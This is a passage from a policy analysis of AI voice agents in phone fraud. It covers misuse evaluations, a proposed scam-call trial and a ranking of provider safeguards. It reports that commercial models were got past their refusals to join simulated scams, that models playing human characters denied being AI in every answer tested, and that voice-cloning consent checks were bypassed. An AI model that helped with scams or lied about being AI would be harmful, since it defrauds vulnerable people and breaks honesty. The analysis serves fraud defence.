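The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested whether chatbots help people plan fraud. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) questioned 14 text models about romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. Police and policy experts checked that the questions were realistic. Half the questions were openly criminal, and the rest asked for the same information with an innocent excuse. A judge model scored more than 20,000 answers on a scale from 1 to 6.

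The model refused or gave only generic material in 88.5% of cases. 5.6% of the answers contained something a criminal could use immediately, compared with 22.5% for two open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards. Requests that gave an innocent excuse got more help than openly criminal ones, but the help was still limited.

Unlike most fraud tests, the one by Mai and colleagues has a baseline, because one of its two scores measures whether an answer is better than what a web search would find. They had experts estimate this instead of asking people to do the searches. But most phone scammers don't lack information. A call centre already has scripts and spends its money on people to read them. The results are therefore reassuring about beginners who want to learn fraud, but much less so about gangs that want to replace their callers with voice agents.

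The UK AI Security Institute tested only text in *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, and warns there that audio, images and video may give criminals a different amount of help. The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* includes a recruitment notice for staff to build tests of AI agents and of models that handle more than text.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists large losses from "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams" among the catastrophic outcomes the company tries to prevent. If a model could contribute substantially to such an outcome, Meta rates it "high risk" and releases it only with safeguards that reduce the risk. To assess fraud risk, Meta's staff and outside experts look for the main bottlenecks in scam operations and test whether the model could remove them. Meta has set a numerical trigger for hacking but not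 for fraud. A model that solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten tries at each, must undergo harder tests.

Meta decided that Muse Spark was not high risk for fraud. The model scored 57.3 on the test with simulated victims, only slightly above the 54.0 scored by the best of four open-weight models. Charlemagne Labs had also concluded that AI could help scammers more with hacking and researching targets than with persuasion, which fits the evidence that cheaper conversation alone won't multiply the number of victims. So Meta's published fraud score measures something Meta doesn't consider the main constraint. The score doesn't cover laundering money or running tens of thousands of fake accounts, which are both on Meta's own list of worrying abilities.

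Comparing each model only with those already available can also hide large cumulative gains. Muse Spark scored about 6% higher than its nearest rival. If every release improved on the last by 6%, no single improvement would look large, but the twelfth release would score about twice as high as the starting point.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an "exploratory" threshold for manipulation, which covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google would release such a model to the public only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. The definition doesn't mention fraud, and it is unclear whether many separate thefts would count as severe harm. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, which partly avoids the problem that each new model may seem to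 add little risk compared with existing ones. However, Google may also consider what other companies' public models can do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

None of these published tests measures spoken scams separately. Meta could build on its rule that adding speech to a model can require a new safety report, and on the experience of the four employees who worked on the experiment with recorded calls. Meta also found that, with their usual safeguards, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 complied with 0.5% of the text scam requests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.4%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 13.1%. All three companies have since released newer models.

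### A trial with live calls

A better test would call people who have agreed to take part but don't know when the call will come. They could sign up for a study knowing that some calls will be deceptive, and it could run for three months, because people who expect a test that day will be on their guard. Some participants will stay suspicious throughout, which would lower compliance with every kind of caller, so the differences between callers should be more reliable than the compliance rates themselves.

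Researchers could credit each participant with £20 in an account created for the study, so that participants have something to lose. The caller would claim to be from the invented company that runs the account and try to get the participant to transfer the money. Anyone who made the transfer would count as having complied, and would get the £20 back at the end. Losing £20 is much less serious than losing one's savings, but an actual transfer is better evidence than a participant saying they might make one.

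The researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. The first would get calls from experienced human callers, such as fundraisers or the security testers companies hire to deceive their own staff. The second would get calls from similar callers with AI help. The third would get calls from a voice agent working alone and built on a safeguarded commercial system, and the fourth from one built on an open-weight model. Google DeepMind (2026) used a similar design to study manipulation, with random assignment, a group that had no contact with AI, and a debriefing afterwards.

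Every caller would have the same story, the same kind of phone number and the personal details that a scam crew would normally buy. The teams building the two agents would get equal time, which would count towards the cost. If the commercial system refused to make the calls, the test would still show that its safeguards had withstood that much effort.

Compliance alone wouldn't show which kind of caller is most useful to a criminal. The table gives invented results for three kinds, each talking to 3,800 people for an average of four minutes. Human callers cost $10 an hour, or $12 with AI help, and an agent costs $4 an hour. One person spends a little over six hours supervising the agents.

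| Caller | People who comply | Cost per success | Human minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced human | 114 (3%) | $22 | 133 |
| Human with AI help | 152 (4%) | $20 | 100 |
| Agent working alone | 76 (2%) | $14 | 5 |

Here the agent persuades a third fewer of the people it reaches than the unaided human does, but it costs the least per success. The difference in labour is much larger. In an eight-hour day, one person could get fewer than four people to comply by calling them, or 96 by supervising agents. That would be real uplift for a small crew, if it could reach 4,800 people a day and cash out the victims' payments.

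### How many people the trial needs

Scam calls rarely succeed, so the trial needs thousands of participants. The usual formula for the number in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. The 1.96 is for 5% significance, a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 2% and 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 people per group.

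| Rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | About 290 |
| 2% and 6% | About 370 |
| 2% and 3% | About 3,800 |
| 2% and 2.5% | About 13,800 |

Four groups of about 3,800 would need about 15,300 people in total. Even if each person kept £20, that would cost about £306,000, roughly 0.5% of what British victims lost in 2025 to scammers impersonating the police or banks.

A real trial would probably need more people. Comparing three groups with the human callers gives three chances of a false positive, and the standard correction for this raises the size of each group to about 5,100. If the rates of 2% and 3% apply only to people who answer, and only 14% do, then even without the correction the trial would have to dial about 27,000 people per group or keep calling back those who don't answer.

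Human callers also differ in skill, so the human group must be larger than it would be if they were all equally skilled. If ten people made 380 calls each, and differences between them accounted for just 0.5% of the variation in results, the group would need to be nearly three times as large. With 100 callers making 38 calls each, it would need to be only about 19% larger, so hiring many callers for a short time is better than hiring a few for months.

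Finding no difference wouldn't prove that agents and humans are equally persuasive. If each succeeded with 3% of 3,800 people, the true gap could still be almost 0.8 percentage points in either direction, about a quarter of the 3% rate.

### Consent, older people and publication

Even a simulated scam call can frighten or humiliate someone. The researchers should avoid stories about relatives in danger, never ask for a real password, and tell participants the truth as soon as the call ends. A person should listen to the agents' calls and be ready to stop them. That person's time shouldn't count towards the human minutes, since a criminal wouldn't pay for it.

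Leaving out older people would make the trial easier to approve but much less useful. The earlier phishing experiment with older volunteers suggests that such research is possible. Mai and colleagues note that AI-written emails deceived 11% of those volunteers. For live calls, researchers could exclude people with dementia or a recent loss to fraud, let each participant name a relative who knows about the study, and begin with a small group to check for distress. They would also need to recruit enough people Ruth Hallam's age or older. If only 760 of the 3,800 people in each group were over 65, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference in that age group, such as 2% versus 4.6%.

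Publishing all the trial materials would give criminals a tested method. The researchers could publish the trial's design, compliance rates and costs, but withhold the scripts, instructions and software settings. The UK AI Security Institute already keeps some of its methods private because they are sensitive. Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, though, as the unexplained fall in Meta's fraud score illustrates. A second team with access to the full materials could repeat part of the trial before publication.

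Criminals could judge from the costs alone whether agents are worth buying. But anyone who buys a service like ATHR can find that out within weeks, while banks and regulators have no comparable way to learn it.

### Results that should prompt action

Companies and regulators should agree on what they would do about each result before they see it. Otherwise, a company will have to decide how much risk is too much when it already has a product ready to sell. The limits below are proposals.

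| Result | Reason to act | Who should act first |
|---|---|---|
| An agent costs less per success than a human paid $3 an hour | Even compounds with captive workers would save money by switching | AI and phone providers |
| One person with agents gets ten times as many successes per hour as a human caller | A small crew could call on the scale of a call centre | AI and phone providers |
| A commercial agent succeeds at least half as often as an open-weight one | The safeguards prevent no more than half of the successes | The commercial provider, before release |
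| An open-weight agent matches experienced callers | Restricting commercial systems can no longer contain the risk | Banks and phone companies |
| An agent is twice as successful as humans with people over 65 | The extra losses would fall on people with little time to rebuild their savings | Everyone above |

The limits of ten times and half are judgements, and someone who puts more weight on the honest uses of voice agents could reasonably set them higher. The invented results show why one limit isn't enough. Human callers paid $3 an hour would cost about $7 per success, half as much as the agent, so a scam compound would have no reason to switch. But one person with agents gets about 27 times as many successes per hour, which would give a crew with few workers a very good reason to use them.

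Meta added safeguards to Muse Spark for chemical and biological weapons because it couldn't rule out that the model would help with them. That standard would be too strict for fraud, because small trials will almost never rule out some added harm. It would be more sensible to act when the best estimate of added harm passes a limit, and to enlarge the trial when the result is close to that limit.

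Any limit based on a laboratory trial may be a poor guide to crime. Criminals choose their own targets and change their stories whenever one stops working, while the trial would use the same story for months. They also have to get past banks, which the trial leaves out. Fraud might therefore stay flat after an agent exceeded every limit, or double while every result stayed within them. These are strong reasons not to use the trial as a forecast. Limits still seem worth having, because companies will release voice agents anyway and need some basis for deciding when to hold one back. The limits should change as evidence from real cases comes in.

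### What incident data could add

Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely identify the AI model or describe how well existing defences worked. Police could start by randomly sampling 1,000 reported phone scams a year and using call recordings and phone-company records to establish whether a person, a recorded message or a voice agent made each call. If agents had made 5% of the calls, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, so police could detect a rise to 10% the following year.

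For each case, investigators should also record which stages of the fraud people handled, how much the victim lost, and whether the bank tried to stop the payment. Victims' reports leave out calls that failed, so providers would need to share how many calls each suspicious account made before they closed it. Better records could affect decisions to release models, because Google already considers the number and severity of past incidents when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

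Incident data could also measure uplift in a way no trial can. When a provider closes a gang's accounts, investigators could count the gang's victims in the weeks before and after. If the gang went back to human callers and found just as many victims, the agents had only been saving it money, but if the number fell and stayed down, they had been adding victims.

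## Which provider safeguards would reduce the added risk

A provider is a company that supplies the language model, synthetic voice, agent platform or phone connection behind a call. Providers can do most to reduce fraud by making criminals' accounts hard to replace. This requires identity checks, limits on new accounts, and monitoring of all the calls an account makes. Checking each conversation in isolation, or relying on customers to be honest, does much less.

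A safeguard is more useful if it interrupts a stage the criminal can't skip, adds a substantial cost to each call, and still works when the criminal changes supplier. Many safeguards don't meet the last condition. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that people the company banned increasingly used several companies' models. The next edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), adds that they rarely use only one platform.

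### What providers' rules require

Providers' rules already prohibit fraud. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban scams and impersonation, and ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) treats even a failed attempt to break its rules as a violation. The companies differ more in what they require customers to do, as set out in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents Terms* (2026), LiveKit's *Terms of Service* and Twilio's *Voice Services Policy*.

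| Provider | What it supplies | Rules that bear most on scam calls |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models and voices | Customers who create a voice from a written description must disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Companies that resell direct access to its models need approval. |
| ElevenLabs | Voices and an agent platform | Customers must tell people that they are talking to an AI, who is calling and why, and let them opt out of further calls. |
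| LiveKit | An agent platform | Customers alone are responsible for telling people that they are talking to an AI. |
| Twilio | Phone connections | Customers may not falsify caller ID, attract too many complaints, make many unanswered calls from one number, or make mostly very short calls. |

Most of these rules are promises that the customer makes. Fraudsters will promise to disclose that their caller is an AI and then break that promise, so a rule protects people only if the provider can find out who is breaking it.

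### Refusals and conversation filters

Models' refusals add little to a determined criminal's costs, because they delay setup but don't make each call more expensive. In 2024, Figueiredo, Fang and their colleagues got commercial models to take part in simulated scams even though the models were trained to refuse. Newer models reject openly criminal requests far more often, but a criminal's request can look much like one from a bank that wants an agent for its fraud department. A model that refused every such request would be useless to those banks.

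A conversation filter checks what the agent and the other person say. Gressel and colleagues tested three that developers can add to their products: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues covering the friendly stages of a romance scam, and experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues. The filters correctly identified none. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8%, but always for the wrong reason. For example, it flagged a friendly joke about awkwardness as harassment.

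Llama Guard did much better on blunter scams, flagging 97.6% of the dialogues about unpaid tax and 75.6% of those about fake overpayments. The other two filters flagged none, because they look for abusive language, not fraud. The tax dialogues are the closest to phone impersonation, so filters may do better on calls than they did on romance scams. But GPT-4.1 wrote the tax dialogues to be urgent and threatening. A calm voice telling Ruth Hallam that her savings are in danger might be harder to catch.

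Llama Guard also flagged one of 250 ordinary chats (0.4%). Even a rate this low can produce many false alarms, because honest calls greatly outnumber scams on most platforms. If 100 of a platform's 100,000 calls were scams, the filter would, at these rates, catch 98 of them and flag about 400 honest calls, so four in five alarms would be false. The true false-alarm rate is uncertain because the test produced only one error in 250 chats. It could be as high as 2.2%, which would mean about 2,200 false alarms. The filter would probably flag genuine calls from a bank's fraud team more often than ordinary chats, because those calls sound more like scams.

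A narrow filter might work better. Consumer Reports, an American testing organisation, has proposed that voice companies block audio containing phrases common in scams, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. Real banks don't ask customers to move savings to a "safe account", so stopping agents from making that request would interrupt few honest calls. The filter would have to recognise the request in any wording but let through a bank's warning about the scam.

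Filters that react to scam language alone would also block people trying to protect themselves. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

ElevenLabs' *Our layered safety framework for AI agents* describes guardrails, tests and monitoring that help a business control its agent. These protect an honest business from a misbehaving agent, but if the business itself is fraudulent, the public needs checks that the business can't disable.

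### Predicting where a call is heading

Most scam detectors classify a call after it has ended, when the victim may already have lost money. In *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a scammer would do next. They took 5,645 artificial scam calls in Chinese and labelled each of the scammers' 35,340 turns by tactic, such as building trust or applying pressure. After each turn, their models estimated whether the scammer would soon ask for personal information or money.

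The researchers set the alarm to go off in at most 10% of the calls that never reached the harm in question. In 40 of the test calls, the scammer asked for information first and money later. One model gave a warning at least one turn before the request for money in 30 of these calls (75%), compared with 28 (70%) when it couldn't use the tactic labels.

A version of GPT-4.1 mini trained for the task gave early warning in 93% of the 27 calls where the scammer asked for money without first asking for information, but in only 18% of calls where the scammer asked for information first. Scammers averaged 6.3 turns per call, so a warning one turn ahead might leave only seconds to act.

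Every call in the test was a scam, so the 10% limit doesn't show how often the system would interrupt honest calls, a question Lee and colleagues leave for future work. If the rate for honest calls were also 10%, the platform with 100,000 calls, 100 of them scams, would get almost 10,000 false alarms. The researchers intend the system for calls another detector has already flagged. It could then help a provider choose between a warning about passwords and an alert to the victim's bank.

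### Why an account reveals more than a call

A bank's agent and a thief's agent can use identical words to report an unusual payment and ask the customer to confirm some details, so a filter that checks only one conversation can't tell them apart. The provider can find more clues in the account's activity across calls. A thief may claim to represent three banks in one afternoon, call people with no connection to the business registered on the account, and change phone numbers every few days.

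Providers can also identify scam accounts by combining weak evidence from many calls. Suppose a filter flags 5% of scam calls and 1% of legitimate ones, which makes it nearly useless for judging a single call. Over 1,000 calls, a scam account would collect about 50 flags and a legitimate account about ten. A provider that investigated every account with more than 30 flags in 1,000 calls would catch nearly all the scam accounts and hardly ever investigate a legitimate one.

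That calculation assumes the filter's mistakes are independent, but often they won't be. A debt collector that opens every call with the same stern sentence might set off the filter every time. A person should therefore look at the account before the provider closes it.

The provider also has to know which calls belong together. If the gang spread its 1,000 calls over 100 accounts, each account would collect about one flag at most. Developers on OpenAI's platform can attach a code identifying the end user to each request, but OpenAI's *Safety best practices* only recommends this. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the codes don't carry over between sessions, so developers have to send them each time.

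OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) says the company found and banned scam networks that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and impersonation and probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* says the company monitors its voice models the same way as its text models. The Moderation API's filter is only one tool that OpenAI gives developers, so its poor results don't show how well the company's own monitoring works.

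Counts of banned accounts are weak evidence about fraud. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million in the previous six months. Those totals cover every kind of violation and don't show how many banned users returned with new accounts, which determines whether a ban hinders a criminal.

### What it costs to lose an account

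Requiring convincing identity documents at signup would force a banned gang to buy new ones before returning, which it can otherwise do within minutes if signing up takes only an email address. Compound workers have paid $70 to $100 for the documents behind a social media profile, so $100 is a reasonable guess for what an account with a voice provider would cost.

The table applies that price to the hypothetical gang from earlier, whose second list of people was worth calling only with voice agents.

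| Conversations before the provider closes the account | Account cost per conversation | Profit per conversation, first list | Profit per conversation, second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.10 | $4.40 | $0.40 |
| 200 | $0.50 | $4.00 | $0.00 |
| 50 | $2.00 | $2.50 | −$1.50 |
| 20 | $5.00 | −$0.50 | −$4.50 |

If a provider closed accounts after 200 conversations, the gang could no longer profit from the second list, though the first would remain very profitable. Doubling the price of an account raises the gang's cost per conversation as much as closing the account after half as many conversations. Identity checks, which raise the price, and monitoring, which speeds up closure, therefore each make the other more effective.

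Limiting outbound calls from new accounts keeps the number of conversations low until complaints arrive. Suppose the first complaints take two days. In the invented trial results, one person supervising agents could reach 4,800 people a day, or 9,600 in that time. If the provider allowed a new account 50 call attempts a day and 14% of people answered, the account would reach 14 people in the same two days. At $100 per account, even the first list would then lose money.

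If a provider raised an account's limit simply because time had passed, gangs would open accounts early and leave them idle until the limit rose. The provider should instead raise the limit when a customer proves its identity or builds up a record without complaints.

Current checks are patchier. ElevenLabs' *Safety* says the company vets customers at sign-up, and its terms allow it to ask for proof of identity, business and purpose before it assigns a phone number. But customers can connect another company's phone line instead. OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations, according to the change log in its usage policies.

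Agent platforms such as ElevenLabs, Bland and Vapi are a good place for call limits, because the platform runs the conversation whichever phone company carries it. Twilio's limit on very short calls is better suited to robocalls, which often end within seconds. A good voice agent keeps people talking for minutes, so its average call would be long enough to avoid the limit. Twilio's limit on unanswered calls is more useful, although it applies to each number separately and a gang can use many numbers.

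Limiting new customers to 50 call attempts a day would also delay honest callers. *APA Comments*, from the American privacy organisation EPIC, points out that many AI calls are simple messages such as reminders of medical appointments. A new clinic with 300 patients to remind would need six days. The provider could lift the limit once the clinic proved its identity, but a sole trader with few official papers might wait longer.

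### Telling people that the caller is an AI

Gressel and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to play a human character, then asked them whether they were AI. They asked each model five versions of the question, 20 times each, and got no admission in any of the 300 answers. Current models may disclose that they are AI more often, but a provider shouldn't depend on that when it could play a recorded disclosure at the start of every call.

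ElevenLabs' *Disclosure requirements* tells customers to give notice that the voice is AI before the conversation begins, but leaves them to add the notice themselves. A notice that customers couldn't remove would be harder to evade and would add a few seconds to each call for honest businesses.

Even then, a notice that the caller is an AI might not prevent many bank impersonation scams, since most of ViKing's participants said they had recognised the AI and about half gave away the secret anyway. The notice would do far more to stop a caller who claims to be the victim's grandson.

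The AI Security Institute's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* announces research on how well people can tell AI from humans in live voice conversations, which may provide better evidence.

American law already restricts AI calls. In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) explains that callers generally need prior consent, must identify themselves and, in many cases, must let people opt out. Companies that call without consent risk class-action lawsuits.

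An explicit duty to disclose that a caller is an AI is less settled. The FCC proposed new rules on AI calls later in 2024 and asked for comments on technology that could warn people about such calls. *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules* (2026), by CallSphere, a company that sells voice agents, describes the disclosure rule as still unsettled. LeadingAge, an association of services for older people, reports that two senators introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require voice assistants to disclose that they are AI.

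Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Velluto, a small voice company, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for this requirement, but an amendment in July changed some of the Act's deadlines.

People already committing fraud have little reason to fear a penalty for concealing that a voice is AI, but laws on AI calls can help providers spot them. American law bans most AI calls to homes without consent, so a platform has good reason to question a new customer who wants to call thousands of strangers. The consent rule doesn't help with ATHR, where the victim places the call.

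### Consent checks for cloned voices

A company can check that a speaker has agreed before cloning their voice. This helps when the victim knows the voice, as in a call from a supposed relative, but not in Ruth's bank scam, where any voice will do. Losses to distress scams made up only about $5 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI counted for 2025. These scams still deserve attention because the caller with the sister's cloned voice was the most persuasive in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues.

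In its March 2025 review, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, Consumer Reports says four of the six services failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked customers only to tick a box saying they had permission. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers easily got past that. Only Descript's recorded consent statement was somewhat effective.

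Opening an account was just as easy, since Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address, according to Claburn. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the review was small and relied partly on what companies said about themselves. That limits what it shows about the whole industry, but getting past a check even once shows that the check can fail.

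Some companies now describe stronger checks on voice cloning. ElevenLabs says it blocks clones of celebrities and other "high risk" voices, and requires verification for its professional cloning tool. OpenAI's *Text to speech* says that only eligible customers can clone a voice and that the speaker must record a consent phrase. Microsoft requires the speaker to record a statement naming themselves and the company that will use the voice. Blocking celebrity voices won't stop scammers from cloning a private person's voice, but requiring a recorded statement from the speaker might.

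OpenAI also lets any customer of its developer platform create a voice from a written description, without requiring a consent recording. This is reasonable because the tool doesn't copy anyone's voice, but a generated voice is enough for a scammer posing as a bank employee.

Speechify seems to have improved less. In July 2026, Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reported that UCLA law students had opened accounts with just an email address, found that the consent step verified nothing, and got the service to read several known scam messages aloud in cloned and ready-made voices. The cheapest plan with cloning costs $228 a year ($19 a month, billed annually). The federation wants regulators to act against Speechify, so it had a reason to look for failures, but anyone with an account could repeat the tests.

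Companies could settle some of these doubts with their own records. The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) announces letters to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reports that the letters ask how many users each company has flagged and what share it caught before they generated a voice, figures that would be better evidence than a list of safeguards.

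Strict checks on voice cloning could shut out some of the people who need it most. ElevenLabs helps people who have lost their speech through illness or accident get their old voices back. They can't record a consent phrase, so providers need another way to confirm their identity.

### Watermarks and shared abuse reports

A watermark or signed label can show that AI produced a piece of audio. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* says ElevenLabs attaches signed data to its audio. A phone call transmits only sound, so data attached to the file wouldn't reach the person who answers. A mark hidden in the sound might survive the call, but that person's phone would need software to detect it.

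Watermarks are more useful to investigators. ElevenLabs offers a public tool that estimates whether its own products generated a clip. If Ruth's bank had a recording of the call, police could run it through the tool and, if it matched, ask ElevenLabs which account made the voice. The tool doesn't make the call more expensive, and a criminal can avoid it by using another company's voice.

Companies can trace a scam better if they share what they know. The phone company can see the numbers and call lengths, the model provider can see the words, and the bank can see the payment. If Ruth's bank reported the number that called her, the phone company could identify the agent platform. The platform could then close the account and warn competitors about the documents the customer had used. The gang would need new documents to move to another supplier.

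OpenAI says it already shares insights with partners "where appropriate", and ElevenLabs refers illegal activity to the police and takes reports from the public. There is little public evidence on how often these reports lead another company to close an account.

Sharing reports could also do the most harm to an honest business. A mistaken ban by one provider is a nuisance, but if every provider copied it, the business might lose its phone lines and AI tools on the same day. Providers should check the evidence themselves before acting on a shared report, and let the business appeal.

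### Open-weight models

A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids most of these safeguards, because no AI company can monitor its calls or close its account. The model may also comply with scam requests, as DeepSeek V3 did in Meta's tests. Strict rules for commercial providers could therefore burden clinics and banks while the most capable criminals switched to open-weight models.

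Many criminals still use commercial products, including the compound workers who paste victims' messages into ChatGPT. Gressel and colleagues tested commercial safeguards partly because those companies host the most powerful models. With a more reliable agent, criminals lose fewer victims to technical mistakes, so they have a reason to keep using the best products.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that building a system would also cost $16,120. Spread over 10,000 conversations, that would add $1.61 to the cost of each, enough to make the second list unprofitable. Over 100,000 conversations, it would add 16 cents.

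Setup costs and poor reliability are only temporary barriers, however. One skilled developer can build a system and sell it to many gangs, as ATHR's seller does, and free models keep improving. Controls on phone access should remain useful for longer, because even a gang with its own model has to reach Ruth through a phone network. Gangs can get access through SIM boxes or careless phone companies, but equipment and numbers cost money, and phone companies can block them.

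If only AI platforms had identity checks and call limits, these safeguards would stop working once a free model was good enough to make the calls. This is a strong reason to put them at phone companies too.

### Ranking the safeguards

The table lists the safeguards from most to least likely to reduce the fraud that voice agents add.

| Safeguard | Stage it interrupts | What it adds to criminals' costs | How easily they can switch supplier | Evidence |
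|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity checks | Reaching targets | New documents after every ban | Easily between AI platforms, less easily between phone companies | Weak, based on cost estimates |
| Monitoring across calls | Reaching and persuading | Lost accounts and numbers | Easily if new accounts are cheap | Moderate that it finds scam networks, weak on how much fraud it prevents |
| Limits on new accounts' calls | Reaching targets | Many more accounts for the same number of calls | Easily unless phone companies also set limits | Weak, based on cost estimates |
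| Shared abuse reports | Reaching targets and cash-out | New documents for every supplier | Less easily, since bans can follow them | Weak |
| Conversation filters | Persuading | Interrupted calls | Easily | Moderate for blunt scams in artificial dialogues, weak for real calls |
| Consent checks for cloning | Persuading, when the caller poses as someone the victim knows | A little time or money | Easily | Strong that some checks fail, weak on the benefit of better ones |
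| AI disclosure | Persuading | Some lost victims, if the provider enforces it | Easily | Strong that 2025 models would deny being AI, weak on the benefit of a notice |
| Model refusals | Setup | Some extra work | Easily | Strong that criminals can get past them |
| Watermarks | None during the call | Almost nothing | Easily | Weak |

The top-ranked safeguards have some of the weakest direct evidence. Researchers can test a filter or a consent check in an afternoon, but measuring whether identity checks reduce fraud would require a provider's private records and months of calls. The ranking therefore relies on the cost calculation, whose numbers are partly invented. If documents cost $10 instead of $100, a provider would have to close accounts after 20 conversations instead of 200 to make the second list worthless.

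AI disclosure could rank higher among these safeguards if a trial found that a spoken notice made people much less likely to pay scammers. Providers could reasonably require it before such a trial because it costs honest businesses little. Strict call limits need more care because they delay useful calls, so verified businesses should be able to get them lifted quickly.

These safeguards would affect small crews more than scam compounds. A compound that lost its accounts could put captive workers back on the phones, while a crew of two would have nobody to make the calls.
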